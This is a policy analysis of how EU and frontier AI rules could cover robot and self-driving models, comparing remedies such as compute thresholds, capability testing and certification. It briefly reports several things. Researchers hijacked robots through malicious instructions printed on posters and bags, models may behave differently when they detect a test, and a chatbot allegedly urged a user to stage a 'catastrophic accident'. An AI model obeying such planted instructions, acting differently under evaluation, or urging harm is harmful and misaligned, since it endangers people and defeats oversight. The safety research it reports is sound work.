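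**Weapons and hacking.** A model that outputs only movements can't write malicious code or a recipe for a pathogen. Google makes a limited version of this point about its on-robot model. The Physical AI Safety Institute accepts that an AI system today could more easily persuade people to act for it than control a robot. It argues that this will change, and that a sufficiently capable robot could collect the parts of a weapon, assemble them and put the weapon in a crowded place.

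Current success rates suggest that such a robot is some way off. A robot that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time would complete a 20-step assembly about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). At 80 per cent per step, the figure is about 1 per cent. These figures assume that the robot can't retry a failed step and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A robot that could retry would do better, although it couldn't make many mistakes with dangerous chemicals.

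The institute illustrates the human bottleneck with a lawsuit over Google's Gemini. The chatbot allegedly told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck at a Miami airport storage unit. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The institute thinks an AI system with a robot body wouldn't have had this problem, but by its own account the truck's absence mattered at least as much as the man's reluctance, and a robot would also have had to wait for the truck.

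A related objection is that any dangerous general abilities are in the base model, which frontier rules already cover. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) supports the first part, tracing much of the general knowledge in vision-language-action models to the internet data used to train their base models. The data a robot company adds, such as recordings of towel folding, doesn't teach the model dangerous subjects such as virology.

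The second part is true of Gemini Robotics if its Gemini base is above the thresholds, but not of most robot models. OpenVLA's base model, Llama 2, is far too small. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is probably below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Alibaba would have only the lighter duties. But a chatbot built on either model would be in the same position as a robot. If models of that size turn out to be dangerous, lawmakers should lower the threshold for all base models instead of writing a special rule for robots.

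The objection is weakest for risks that arise when developers turn a base model into a robot controller. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which researchers bypassed a robot's language-based safeguards by putting malicious instructions on posters and bags. The attack worked in different lighting and from different distances and angles. Testing the base model in a chat window wouldn't reveal this, and a machinery inspector might not think to look for it. Some sceptics regard robot risks as ordinary language-model risks. Perlo and colleagues agree that the two overlap, but argue that safer language models wouldn't prevent every failure in the finished product.

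Both the Physical AI Safety Institute and Alt's group are setting up organisations to work on these problems, so they have a reason to emphasise how neglected the problems are. Their evidence is good enough to justify testing converted models, but not to show that a robot model needs every frontier duty.

### The cost of a second set of rules

Industry's main objection is that robots and machines already have safety rules and that a second set would add more burden than protection. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said in April 2026 that the AI Act added oversight where sector rules already applied, and that most of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States (The Star, *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*, 2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to push for exempting industrial AI "where possible" (Rinke and Burger, *Germany's Merz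 says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, 2026). Holger Lösch of the BDI, Germany's main industry federation, wanted AI in robots to stay under product law without a parallel testing and documentation regime.

The campaign largely succeeded. Member states rejected weaker rules for industrial AI in April, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026), but on 6 May negotiators agreed that the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply directly to machinery. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the change as one of industry's key proposals, which more than 50 trade associations had supported in a joint letter. In that letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" and named carmaking among the affected sectors. The complaint fits machinery better than cars, because vehicles had been exempt from most of the Act's high-risk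 requirements since 2024.

DIGITALEUROPE estimated that the change would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in its first year. If the figure is right, that is a serious sum for a robot start-up. But it is an industry group's maximum, and the saving depends on what replaces the old duties. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that health and safety protection has to stay at an equivalent level. A manufacturer would save the cost of a second assessment but still have to do most of the testing.

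Even VDMA, the machine makers' association, said during the negotiations that it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a halfway solution that created more confusion. It still wanted to avoid "burdensome double regulation", as its deputy director Hartmut Rauen put it, quoted in Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy in the implementation*.

Trade unions opposed the move. industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, called it a mistake to assume that product safety law alone could deal with the risks of AI. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, joined AlgorithmWatch, The Future Society and others in asking politicians to keep one AI law for all sectors. Testing companies earn money from assessments, so they too have an interest in the dispute. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*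 warns that, although manufacturers can rely on technical standards until 2028, standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

Both sides were arguing about high-risk systems, where the machine's manufacturer has most of the duties. But under frontier rules, the model's developer tests for dangerous abilities once, however many machines use the model. Machinery law doesn't cover whether a model can hack a network, so that test wouldn't duplicate anything. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that made every robot manufacturer repeat the test.

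### Changing which models count

Each of the six main ways to redraw the line would cover a different set of models. The table shows how they would apply to the five test models.

| Remedy | Gemini Robotics 2 | OpenVLA | Tesla Full Self-Driving 15 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add movement to the EU's criterion | Yes, as now | No, slightly too little compute | Yes, unless excluded as narrow | Probably not, as now | Yes, as now |
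| Separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, counting base models | Yes | No, slightly too little compute | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Designation by tested capability | Possibly | No | No | No | Only if tested after further training |
| Duties on large developers | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier-type duties in product law | Once in a robot | Once in a robot | Yes | Once in a car | No |
| Certification of general-purpose robots | Once in a robot | Once in a mobile robot | No | No | No |

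**Adding movement to the EU's criterion** would be the easiest change, because the European Commission could make it by revising its own guidelines. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would count as general-purpose if it could generate movements, even if it couldn't produce language. This would help most if a company trained a very large humanoid model from scratch without language output. The model would normally be covered, and the company could avoid the duties only by showing that the model was an exception.

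Tesla's network would probably also meet the new criterion. Tesla would have to argue that driving is too narrow a task, and it would probably be right. Most other carmakers with large driving networks would need the same argument. The Commission could avoid this by counting movement only if the model can use it for a wide range of tasks, but that would bring back the old dispute about what a task is.

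Adding movement would have little effect on companies that retrain other people's models. OpenVLA's developers, for example, used too little compute to have duties of their own under the Commission's one-third rule. To cover them, the Commission would have to change that rule as well. Even then, developers of models below 10^25 FLOP would have only duties such as documentation and a copyright policy, which wouldn't make a robot any safer.

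**A separate threshold for embodied models** would follow the example of the lower US threshold for models trained on biological data, but the number would be hard to choose. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would miss OpenVLA, π0.5 and Figure AI's Helix, three of the models it would presumably be meant to cover, while 5 × 10^22 would include all three. But even a small robot model built on a recent base model such as Qwen3 is far above both figures before it is trained on any robot data, so either threshold would cover a student who adapted such a model to a toy arm.

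Leaving out the base model doesn't solve the problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends excluding open resources from the count, which would presumably include a base model that anyone can download. The student would no longer be covered, but OpenVLA's total would fall to 10^22 FLOP, and most similar robot models would also be far below the threshold. The paper also recommends counting the large "teacher" models that developers use to train smaller ones, which would at least stop a carmaker from reporting only the compute for the small network in the car.

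Such a threshold is also less likely to work for robots than for chatbots. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that even for language models, no research shows that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is a rough proxy, and developers have an incentive to stay just below it. It is an even rougher proxy for robots, because their abilities depend heavily on scarce robot data.

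**Designation by tested capability** avoids the proxy. A regulator could designate a robot model if, for example, it could carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure or it obeyed an instruction to hurt someone. OpenVLA would probably fail the laboratory test because it isn't dexterous enough. Gemini Robotics 2 might pass, depending on how hard the test was. These tests wouldn't apply to Tesla's and NVIDIA's driving models. However, the regulator might wrongly designate a laboratory robot whose legitimate job is to handle dangerous chemicals.

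Nobody would know which models to designate until someone ran the tests. Alt and colleagues expect realistic tests of robots to be expensive, and they warn that a model may detect a simulation and behave differently in it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new legal duties. Such a rule would therefore need compulsory tests or independent testers.

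A little further training turned the smaller version of Cosmos 3 into a leading robot-arm controller, so the tests need to cover more than the model as released. A regulator would have to assess what a moderately skilled user could turn the model into, which is harder to measure than what it can do at release.

### Changing who has the duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their sample text would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI. The company would have to manage the risks of its work as a whole, including security and the internal use of its models. Regulators would no longer need to decide whether Gemini Robotics is a new model or a version of an old one.

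This approach would clearly cover Google and very probably NVIDIA, so it would include all the Gemini Robotics models, Alpamayo and Cosmos 3. Alpamayo may not need frontier oversight, but including it would add little work if NVIDIA could explain briefly why it considered the model low-risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest borrowing legal tests for companies under common control. Those tests might bring in Waymo, which the Seoul commitments don't cover, along with Google.

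It is harder to say whether Tesla would be covered, because the sample text counts only spending on models meant for "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so the answer again depends on generality. Tesla could argue that driving isn't such a task, though its work on humanoid robots might qualify. XPENG spends about $490 million a year on AI training, which is less than half the sample threshold, but that figure excludes salaries and other research costs.

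This approach would leave out most robot start-ups. Physical Intelligence has raised $1.07 billion in total, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute, and Figure AI $1.9 billion. Neither could spend a billion dollars a year for long. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies and say they have no very good answer. They don't discuss robots or cars, but this weakness may matter most for robots, because even the leading robot models have been cheap to train.

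**Frontier-type duties inside product law** would cover small companies too. For example, a robot manufacturer might have to test for hidden instructions in the robot's surroundings, or prepare for a malicious update to the whole fleet. Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting robots install updates only while connected by wire to an authorised charging station. That would block many over-the-air attacks, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had broken into the manufacturer's own update system.

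The EU could do some of this when it writes AI requirements into machinery law, which is due by August 2028. Those requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity, which could plausibly cover attacks through posters and bags. A test for weapons knowledge would probably go beyond those rules and need new legislation. The Commission has no deadline for cars.

Product law would still not cover Cosmos 3 Super, because a world model that anyone can download isn't part of a product. Such law would also duplicate work if it required every manufacturer to test the same base model, and few humanoid makers are likely to have experts in bioweapons or hacking. Industry's complaint about double regulation would then be justified, unless manufacturers could rely on the base-model developer's tests.

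**Certification of general-purpose robots** would bar companies from selling a robot to the public until it passed a safety evaluation. Perlo and colleagues propose this, and also a public description of how the developer trained the model and where the robot may operate. Their requirements would vary by use, since a self-driving limousine is more dangerous than a toy. The national AI safety institutes or private laboratories could run the tests.

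Ingold would sort robots by what they can physically do. Smart speakers would be in the lowest tier, followed by mobile robots without arms, then mobile robots with arms and hands, and finally humanoids that care for people. A humanoid running on Gemini Robotics would face strict requirements no matter who built it. So would a household robot running on OpenVLA, even though the model is too small for any frontier definition. A robot arm bolted to a kitchen counter can handle knives and hot pans, but it doesn't fit any of the tiers because it can't move around. The tiers also ignore strength, so a light robot that folds socks would be in the same tier as one that can lift a refrigerator.

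Software updates would be a problem for any certificate. Ingold recommends copying US rules for medical devices, under which a manufacturer can get approval in advance for a planned range of software changes. Because a regulator would have to agree to the plan, this is stricter than EU machinery law, which doesn't treat planned changes as substantial modifications. Vermeer and colleagues would go further and expect manufacturers to justify every physical ability that a robot doesn't need for its job. That would make a hijacked robot less dangerous, but it conflicts with the main commercial reason for building humanoids, that one machine can do many jobs.

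Certification would probably reduce accidents more than any of the other remedies, and it could include tests for hijacking. It would be a poor way to test for knowledge of pathogens or software flaws, which the developer of the base model can do once, before release. It would make sense for the developer to keep doing those tests and for the robot maker to test whatever changed when the model was trained to control movement. The robot maker would then need the developer's results and enough technical access to build on them. The EU doesn't currently require developers to agree to such access for AI in cars and machines.
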